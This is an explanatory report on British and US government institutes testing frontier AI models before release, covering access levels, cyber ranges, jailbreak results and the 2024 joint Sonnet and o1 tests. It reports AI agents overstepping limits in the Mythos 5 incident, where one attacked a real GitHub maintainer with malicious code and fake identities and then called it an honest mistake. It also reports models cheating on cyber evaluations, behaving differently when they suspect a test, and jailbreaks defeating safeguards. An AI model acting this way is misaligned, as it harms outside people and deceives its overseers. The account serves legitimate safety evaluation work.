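# Foreign government institutes testing another country's frontier AI models before release

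## What testing before release involves and which government institutes do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China, and since 2023 several governments have set up technical institutes to assess the models' capabilities themselves. Some of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, in which government staff test a model before the public can use it. The two institutes with the longest record of such tests are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a centre within the US Commerce Department. UK AISI has tested unreleased US models since 2024. US testers examine Chinese models only after the developers have released them.

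No institute has the staff to test every model, so somebody has to decide which ones count as frontier. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post by the AI Security Institute, says the institute prefers to test models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. The institute acknowledged that this rule could miss other risky systems.

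Testing before release is useful mainly because it gives developers and governments time to act. A developer that learns of a flaw in its safeguards a month before launch can fix it before anyone exploits it, and a government that learns a new model is much better at hacking can warn the people who defend networks.

### What the testers look for

Governments test mainly for a few abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The definition in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Developers look for much the same abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy in the 2024 first edition set thresholds for abilities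 of this sort. UK AISI's 2024 list also included the strength of safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm) and effects on society, such as manipulating people's beliefs.

Testers often use capture-the-flag exercises to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. The model runs as an agent, which means it can use software tools and take many steps by itself. A computer can score the exercise because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. UK AISI has since added simulations of complete, multi-stage attacks.

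Weapons are harder to test for, because testers can't safely let a model help make one to see whether it works. They instead use proxies, either questions from domain experts or harmless tasks that require similar skills. They also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do on a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. The method is still unsettled, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

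To assess autonomy, testers check whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. Safeguards are separate from ability. If two models can explain equally well how to grow a pathogen, the one with safeguards that a simple trick can bypass is more dangerous to release.

A test task is useful only if it is part of a realistic way to cause harm. If the concern is inexperienced attackers, the prompts should be ones they would write. The AI Security Institute suggested taking these from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. It also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

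### One test from start to finish

A test begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. The British and US institutes both rely on voluntary agreements. An agreement has to settle which version of the model the testers may use and how each side will protect the other's secrets. The US agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's announcement of the newest ones, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

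The developer then gives the testers access to a near-final version, usually on its own servers. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a November 2025 report on a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic. Strictly speaking, the findings apply only to the version tested, because the developer may continue training the model or change its filters afterwards.

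How much testing an institute can do depends on how much time it has. In 2024 UK AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. The light tier consisted of automated tests and took one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report. If it turned up something worrying, a standard tier followed, with another week or two of manual work on prompts and attacks. After that came an elevated tier of several weeks, with full teams of experts and possibly an uplift study. Ten days of access before launch would therefore allow for the light tier and little else. The institute listed as an open question how often a light test might miss what a deeper one would find.

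Most of the skill in testing goes into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. A model that fails on a plain first request may succeed with a better prompt, a set of tools, repeated attempts or some extra training on similar tasks. The AI Security Institute listed all of these among its methods, along with breaking safeguards that hide an ability, but thought it was still far from being able to claim that it matched the best performance a determined user could get. In mid-2026 it reported that raising the usual limits on computing changed the measured capability of agents and even how fast the frontier appeared to move. Elicitation can also inflate results if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so they keep separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

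In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations in a small number of runs of a cyber evaluation. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most evaluation work, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer has good reason to ask about the security of another country's institute before lending it an unreleased model.

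Test scores mean little without a comparison. A score of 60 per cent on a set of biology questions could be alarming or trivial, depending on how a trained biologist or last year's best model does on the same set. UK AISI therefore also runs its tests on publicly available models and on people, choosing experts or novices depending on whose attacks it is assessing. The human scores depend on how long the volunteers had, whether they could use the internet and whether they had any reason to try hard. Another language model grades the open-ended answers against an expert's rubric, and the institute calibrates that grader against marks from human experts. Solving a task does not always prove that a model has the skill being tested, because models can cheat. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

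Testers report their findings privately to the developer. If they find a way around a model's filters, they can describe the attack so that the developer can fix the filters. In the United States, specialists from other parts of government may take part in the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Under a voluntary agreement, the company still decides whether to release the model. In 2024, UK AISI considered the science not mature enough for testers to certify a model as safe.

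Institutes do not always publish their test results. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported in February 2024 that UK AISI would keep its detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. Later that year the British and US institutes published joint reports on two US models. The US side has published little since then, and most of the reports on named models in a list of NIST notices concern Chinese models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House also decided in August 2026 not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. A model with no published report may therefore still have been tested.

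### How much access the testers get

A model that breaks into the target system during a test has shown that it can, whatever kind of access the testers had. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused or the testers may have prompted it poorly. Deeper access helps testers rule out these explanations.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
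| Ordinary API access | Send requests to the developer's servers, with all safeguards on | What a member of the public could obtain. A refusal leaves the underlying ability unknown |
| Helpful-only version | Put the same requests to a version that the developer trained to answer without refusing | What the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards, but not how hard that would be |
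| Visible reasoning | Read the working that the model writes before its answer | Whether a failure looks like ignorance, a slip or deliberate holding back, with the caution that the written working may be incomplete |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen tasks | Whether modest training brings out abilities that prompts missed, and whether refusals survive it |
| Weights | Run, alter and inspect the model on the tester's own machines | How the model behaves after changes that a thief or a downloader could make |

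The most useful level of access depends on the purpose of the test. To judge the safeguards, testers need the version that the public will get, filters included, rather than a helpful-only version. The helpful-only version is better for judging ability because testers don't have to spend days breaking the safeguards first. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so the US centre can often measure ability directly.

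A developer takes a large risk in letting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leave its machines, because anyone who copies them has the model. Testing on the developer's servers avoids that risk but can expose the testers' questions to the company. This is awkward for tests concerning weapons because, as UK AISI noted in 2024, working out the paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information.

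### Why open weights remove the need for permission

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone, including a foreign institute, can download, run and alter the model without asking permission. CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was of this kind. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its servers, so UK AISI cannot test an unreleased OpenAI model unless OpenAI gives it access. Once a closed model is on sale, a foreign institute can test it as a customer, but only with the safeguards on and only while the company is willing to serve it.

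Before an open-weight model is released, its weights are on the developer's machines, so a foreign tester needs permission to test it, as with any other model. After release, testers no longer need permission, but nobody can recall the model. If they find a danger then, they can warn defenders but cannot keep the model from the public, and anyone with the weights can try to train the safeguards away.

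How much this delay matters depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. As the gap narrows, a foreign government has more reason to want to examine such models before release, when their weights are not yet public.

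### The British and US institutes

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Before the summit, the government had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The institute was testing unreleased models by February 2024, and it was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff, and is not a regulator. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers. The institute's access to models depends on its agreements with the companies.

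The US body has changed its name twice. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The term refers to AI in general, not specifically to superhuman systems. The centre's official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and UK AISI used the same name in its October post. Most of the centre's published work still uses the name CAISI.

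The centre's first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not separate pre-release tests from post-release ones, so the number of pre-release tests could be much lower.

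Like its British counterpart, the US centre works through voluntary agreements and studies cyber, biological and chemical risks, but its mandate is more openly national. NIST charges it with assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems, including possible backdoors in adversary systems, and with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed tracking competition with China among the centre's focus areas. China also has testing bodies, some of which have examined US models.

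## The British institute's access to US companies' models

Britain has no law requiring developers to submit models for testing. The government first asked for access publicly and at the highest level, and later made voluntary arrangements with individual companies. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google's US parent company. Five months later Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where more governments and companies discussed testing.

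### The promises at Bletchley Park

On the summit's second day, 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but is not listed in the statement on testing.

The UK government's 2023 statement *Safety Testing* supports testing models for harmful capabilities both before and after deployment. It is less definite about who should have access. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries", under their own laws. Where appropriate, they would work with other governments that had "aligned interests". On this wording, the United States had the main responsibility for testing an American model.

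Britain could rely on two weaker passages. In one, governments planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. Under the other, each government remained responsible for protecting its citizens from models deployed on its territory. Neither passage required a company to provide a model by a certain date, in a certain form or for a minimum time. The UK government still presented the outcome as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

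The new British institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. In February of that year, while testing was under way, the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a risk.

In April, Politico reported that most leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release. OpenAI and Meta were close to releasing new models without having given it access, and Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March before the institute had tested them. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to a pre-release test, on its Gemini models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

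When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that the British institute had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with its US counterpart. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of the model and OpenAI's o1.

### What the companies have signed

The companies have given more in practice than they promised in the written arrangements that came later. The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI in July 2025. Both are voluntary and deal mostly with the use of AI in public services and the economy. On safety, both provide for continued work with UK AISI, and the OpenAI memorandum also provides for sharing more technical information about capabilities and security risks. Neither requires the company to hand over a model before release. In September 2025, UK AISI described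 its work with the two companies as "ongoing voluntary collaborations".

Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with the AI Security Institute in December 2025. According to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the memorandum covers shared data and ideas, joint publications and research. The first research topics are how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and how AI affects the economy. The announcement mentions two years of earlier cooperation on testing frontier models but contains no promise about future models.

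Microsoft's arrangement, announced in May 2026, is more directly about testing. It covers evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and researching how society can withstand harm from AI. The institute needs some access to Microsoft's models for this work, but the description would also fit evaluations of models already on sale.

Because these documents are weak, a company can withdraw its cooperation without breaking any of them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from British pre-release testing.

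### How deep the access has gone

The best-documented example of deep access is from 2025, when UK AISI tested the safeguards of two OpenAI products, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, against biological misuse. ChatGPT Agent is a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and software on a user's behalf. OpenAI, which described the work that September, gave the testers helpful-only versions and let them read the reasoning of its safety monitor, a separate system that checks conversations and can block them.

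An outside attacker whose request is refused can't tell whether the model or the monitor blocked it, or how close the attempt came to working. Testers who can read the monitor's reasoning can see why it blocked one request and allowed another, so they can look for a general flaw instead of guessing. They can also use the helpful-only version to check whether an answer obtained by an attack is as useful as the one the model would have given without safeguards. An attack that gets past the monitor but produces a useless answer is less urgent to fix.

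The testers reported more than a dozen weaknesses, which OpenAI addressed by changing the software, changing how it enforced its usage policies, or training its filters on the kind of attack that had worked. Anthropic published a similar account the same month. It had given the British and US institutes early versions of its filters, and one of their findings led the company to redesign part of the protection because a patch would not have been enough.

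The AI Security Institute has since begun testing systems that the public never sees. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use on their own models. These monitors are meant to catch a model that misbehaves inside the company, so a developer must trust the institute a good deal to let it test them.

### The cyber tests of 2026

Most of the institute's detailed public results from 2026 concern hacking. To test complete attacks, it uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit in sequence. The AI agent starts with some access to the network and has to reach the target without human help.

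Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's simulation of an attack on a small company network, a 32-step range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Its advantage over rivals was in combining many steps into one attack, as it was not far ahead of them on separate skills. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks it scored 68.6 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent shortly afterwards, according to gentic.news.

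In May 2026 the institute reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete by themselves doubled every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

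Whether the first Mythos Preview test counts as pre-release depends on what release means. In April, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to a limited group of industry partners, and the institute published its results about a week later. By then some companies had access but the general public did not, so the results could still inform a decision on wider release.

The AI Security Institute acknowledged that these ranges had no staff defending the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real intruder has to worry about both. The institute spent the following months building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency.

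The hardest of these ranges is Zero Energy, which the institute built with the security firm SpecterOps over five months. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a route for the models to find. Zero Energy has no planted route and follows many of the practices recommended for a well-defended company, so a model had to find a way in that the designers had missed.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the cyber range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.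 The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he had expected the range to go unsolved for much longer.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the result is also limited because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with an alert security team would be a harder target. Still, the range was hard enough that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

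The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI released it. The GPT-6 Astra runs probably came after that model's release, because the institute only began building its harder ranges after April and Zero Energy took five months to build. The public learned of both results on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. OpenAI had by then rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute said its findings supported that rating.

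### The Mythos 5 incident

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after an accident in July 2026 and published a detailed analysis of the accident in October. It happened during an exercise meant to compare an old cyber range with a new one, not to assess a model before release.

The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these came from 9 of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run.

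In the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then looked for software that the simulated target might be downloading from the code-sharing site GitHub, and chose a project whose maintainer had no connection with the test. It submitted malicious code as a proposed improvement and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer examined the code and publicly warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 presented the problem as an honest mistake and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but the maintainer never accepted it.

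The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found that the activity had caused no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The institute's own setup was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions ruled out the route the agent needed for the intended solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs live. But the faulty instructions don't explain everything, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. eWeek reported that Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

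A foreign government and a company worked together unusually closely on the investigation. A few researchers at the institute and at Anthropic could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The institute also agreed to share the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They let the model continue in a simulation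 with no internet connection. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It gave the right answer when asked and attacked anyway, so a simple mistake about who was real can't explain the attacks. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

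### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic and the institute both found that newer Claude models attacked far less often in simulations of this kind. In Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training (training intended to make a model act as its developer wants) may have contributed, but the institute thought that part of the improvement might come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

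Its main evidence concerns Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model that never attacked in the reconstructed incident. The model's written reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected this generally held back. Better training, if it explains the improvement, should make the model behave well in ordinary use too, but if the model held back because it suspected a test, it could behave worse with a real customer whose task doesn't look like one.

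Other measurements also show that models often suspect they are being tested, but not how much this matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's own audits on how often awareness of a test influenced a model's choice. The share of transcripts in which it did rose from 32 per cent for Opus 5 to 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for the later Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

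Awareness of a simulation does not reliably make a model safer. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, but one that believes the people it encounters are simulated may conclude that attacking them hurts nobody. Mythos 5 often gave this justification. GPT-6 Astra recognised simulations so often that the researchers left it out of the summary experiment, yet in September the AI Security Institute had reported that the model attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

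Anthropic's explanation and the institute's could both be partly right. To find out how much each explains, researchers would need to compare the same model with and without the suspicion, or know what changed in its training. The institute had full access to the models' reasoning, but said it would need detailed information about the training process to explain why Mythos 5's answers and actions diverged. The deepest access it has described so far does not include this information.

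### Whether the access is worth much

Critics have long argued that the institute's access is too shallow and too brief to protect the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected in 2024 that the tests depended on the companies' goodwill and that the government could not stop the release of a model it found unsafe.

Since then, access has become much deeper, but it can still be short. The Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days. That is enough for an automated test, since the institute can run many attempts at once, but it leaves very little time to find behaviour that only appears after weeks of use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* illustrates this with Anthropic's own experience. The company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos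 Preview, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use. A foreign institute with a few days and less information would probably have missed it too. The article still describes tests before deployment as necessary, but recommends putting more weight on gradual release and continued monitoring.

The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safeguards because of what the testers found, in some cases before public release. The gains from such work also seem to accumulate. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. OpenAI says it rechecks GPT-6 Astra against attacks found in earlier rounds of testing, which should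 keep old weaknesses from returning.

This evidence comes from the institute and the companies, which both have an interest in showing that their cooperation works. A count of repaired weaknesses also leaves out the ones nobody found. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique that could still get past the best-defended systems, so the repairs had made attacks harder but not impossible.

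The fixes also don't resolve the objection that the institute can't block a release. A developer usually wants to repair a hole in its filters, because the hole embarrasses the company and repairing it is less disruptive than a delay. A finding that the model itself is too capable is harder to act on. Although OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" cyber rating, it put the model on sale, relying on its safeguards to make the release acceptable. The British results supported the rating, but the government had no power to prevent the release. It could only warn network defenders and try to persuade the company.

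Companies have lent the institute helpful-only versions of their models and shown it their internal monitors, knowing that a bad result would not automatically stop a launch. They might have shared less with a regulator that could block releases, although a regulator could also have demanded what the institute has to request. The voluntary approach has helped repair safeguards, but it offers much weaker protection against a model that the British government would prefer to keep off the market.

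## The joint US and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

In late 2024 the British institute and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then named, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The institutes published long technical reports, which are among the most detailed public accounts of how governments test unreleased models.

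### The memorandum of April 2024

The two governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including common methods, infrastructure and procedures. They also planned to do research together, explore staff exchanges and jointly test at least one publicly accessible model. Testing an unreleased model together therefore went beyond the memorandum.

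The institutes intended to share information across all their activities, but only as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. Contracts can limit sharing because a developer that gives one institute access to a model can forbid it to pass on the results. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the two would share access to models, which the published summary of the memorandum does not mention.

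When the US institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, NIST announced that the institute would give both companies safety feedback in close collaboration with its British partner. Only the British institute had tested the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, but both institutes had access to the upgraded version.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, under the same name as the June version. US AISI and UK AISI gave the company their findings before the release and published them on 19 November. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" in biology, cyber, software development and safeguards. For comparison, the institutes ran many of the same tests on the June version and on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and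 o1-preview.

Both teams first tried their tests on a separate set of development tasks, read the results and fixed any prompts or tools that were limiting the model's performance. Then they ran the full set. The table gives the main scores. Each ± figure is one standard error, a measure of how much the average might change with a different sample of tasks.

| Test | Tasks and attempts | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model |
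|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, US | 40 public tasks, 10 attempts each | 32.5% solved at least once; 26.5 ± 6.6% of all attempts succeeded | 35% solved at least once; 25.8 ± 6.5% of all attempts succeeded |
| Cyber, British, "technical non-expert" level | 29 tasks, 10 attempts each | 90% solved at least once | 82% (June Sonnet) |
| Cyber, British, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 14 tasks, 10 attempts each | 36% solved at least once | 29% (June Sonnet) |
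| Machine-learning engineering, US | 9 tasks, 5 attempts each | 57.3 ± 7.3% of the way from a baseline to the best human result | 46.2 ± 5.3% (June Sonnet) |
| Software engineering, British | Mostly 10 attempts per task | 66% of attempts | 64% (June Sonnet) |
| General reasoning, British | 3 to 10 attempts per task | 47% of attempts | 35% (GPT-4o) |

Only the US institute published results for biology. It used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks, totalling 1,166 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. For the questions on sequences and cloning, the testers gave the models a programming environment with specialised biology software, because the human experts who answered the same questions also had tools.

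The upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences and about as well on tables. It was significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. The tools clearly helped with sequences but had no clear effect on cloning. These questions test skills a weapons maker might need rather than knowledge of weapons, and the institute did not claim to have measured the danger directly.

For its cyber tests, the British institute used 15 public capture-the-flag tasks and 32 private ones. Experts rated each task by the level of skill they expected it to need. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. Three tasks rated at the next level, "practitioner", or above were not solved by any model.

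The British team also examined some failures by hand, giving the model hints or correcting its course to find out how much help it needed. A failure score alone would not show whether a model needed one hint or lacked the skill altogether. In a task with three vulnerabilities, Sonnet consistently found two but could not exploit the third, even with more hints. In another, the testers supplied the right method and the outline of a program, and the model still failed to write a working attack.

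To test software skills, the US institute used MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning model or make it run faster. The upgraded Sonnet scored higher than the June version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The British tests included repairing faulty servers, debugging small programs and answering questions by browsing the web. The new model's clearest gain was in general reasoning. On the harder machine-learning tasks it succeeded in only 5 per cent of attempts, while the reference models never succeeded.

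Both institutes found the safeguards easy to bypass with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The British team took an attack it had developed against the June model and tried it unchanged on the new one, using requests from a public collection called HarmBench. The new model complied with 77.8 per cent of the requests on the first attempt and 97.8 per cent within five attempts. On difficult but harmless science questions, its accuracy was 60.6 per cent without the attack and 60.1 per cent with it, so the jailbreak did not make the model noticeably less capable.

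The US team tried four attacks and graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how much they would help someone with a harmful request. Without an attack, 98 per cent of the answers got the lowest grade. With each of the four attacks, at least half got a 4 or a 5. The automatic grader was a helpful-only version of the model, lent by Anthropic, because an ordinary model might refuse to read the worst answers. On 50 answers that staff also graded, it matched the staff grade 32 times and was within one point 47 times. That is accurate enough to show that the attacks worked, but not to support fine comparisons between them.

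### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI published their test results on 18 December. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers biology, cyber and software development but not safeguards. The version the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for the public one.

| Test | Tasks and attempts | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
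| Cyber, US | 40 public tasks, 10 attempts each | 45.0 ± 8.0% solved at least once; 34.5 ± 7.1% of all attempts succeeded | 35.0 ± 7.6% solved at least once; 29.8 ± 6.9% of all attempts succeeded |
| Cyber, British, non-expert level | 10 attempts per task | 79% solved at least once | 90% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| Cyber, British, apprentice level | 13 tasks, 10 attempts each | 36% or 46% solved at least once | 46% (upgraded Sonnet) |
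| Machine-learning engineering, US | 10 attempts per task | 47.7 ± 4.0% of the way to the best human result | 48.7 ± 6.9% (o1-preview) |
| Software engineering, British | 10 attempts per task | 50% of attempts | 67% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| General reasoning, British | 3 to 10 attempts per task | 57% of attempts | 58% (o1-preview) |

The technical report gives two figures for o1 at apprentice level, 36 per cent in one part and 46 per cent in another. The institutes' shorter web summary uses 36 per cent. That fits five tasks out of 14 but no whole number out of 13, while 46 per cent is six out of 13. On either figure, o1 did no better than the upgraded Sonnet.

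The early version of o1 often made mistakes when calling software tools or formatting its output. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so they used the development tasks to make more repairs and ran everything again. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. In a British test with tools that might be faulty, o1 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts and o1-preview in 73 per cent. The older model was probably not three times as capable, so the gap may well reflect o1's trouble with tools.

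In biology, the US team tested whether the multiple-choice format had inflated the models' scores. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to write its own answer. Scores fell in four of the five categories. Many of the wrong answers were off by only one, such as a length of 380 where the correct answer was 379. The team also asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. Scored this way, o1 matched the human experts, although it had appeared weaker on single answers.

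The US institute brought in specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who read the records of the cyber runs and commented on how realistic the tasks were and where the models were strong or weak. On machine-learning tasks, the team doubled the number of attempts to ten and allowed the agent more steps. The published averages cover eight tasks, one fewer than in November, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The British institute reported only automated cyber tests and wrote that it had too little time to find the upper limit of o1's abilities.

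These scores are now out of date. No model in either report solved a task in the US cyber benchmark that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 75 minutes. In 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in every run.

### What "joint" meant

The institutes tested the same models during the same period, used the same basic design for their agents, and discussed methods and results. But each ran its own tests and reported its own scores, and most of the tasks were different. Only the US institute published biology results, because the British institute withheld its findings without giving a reason.

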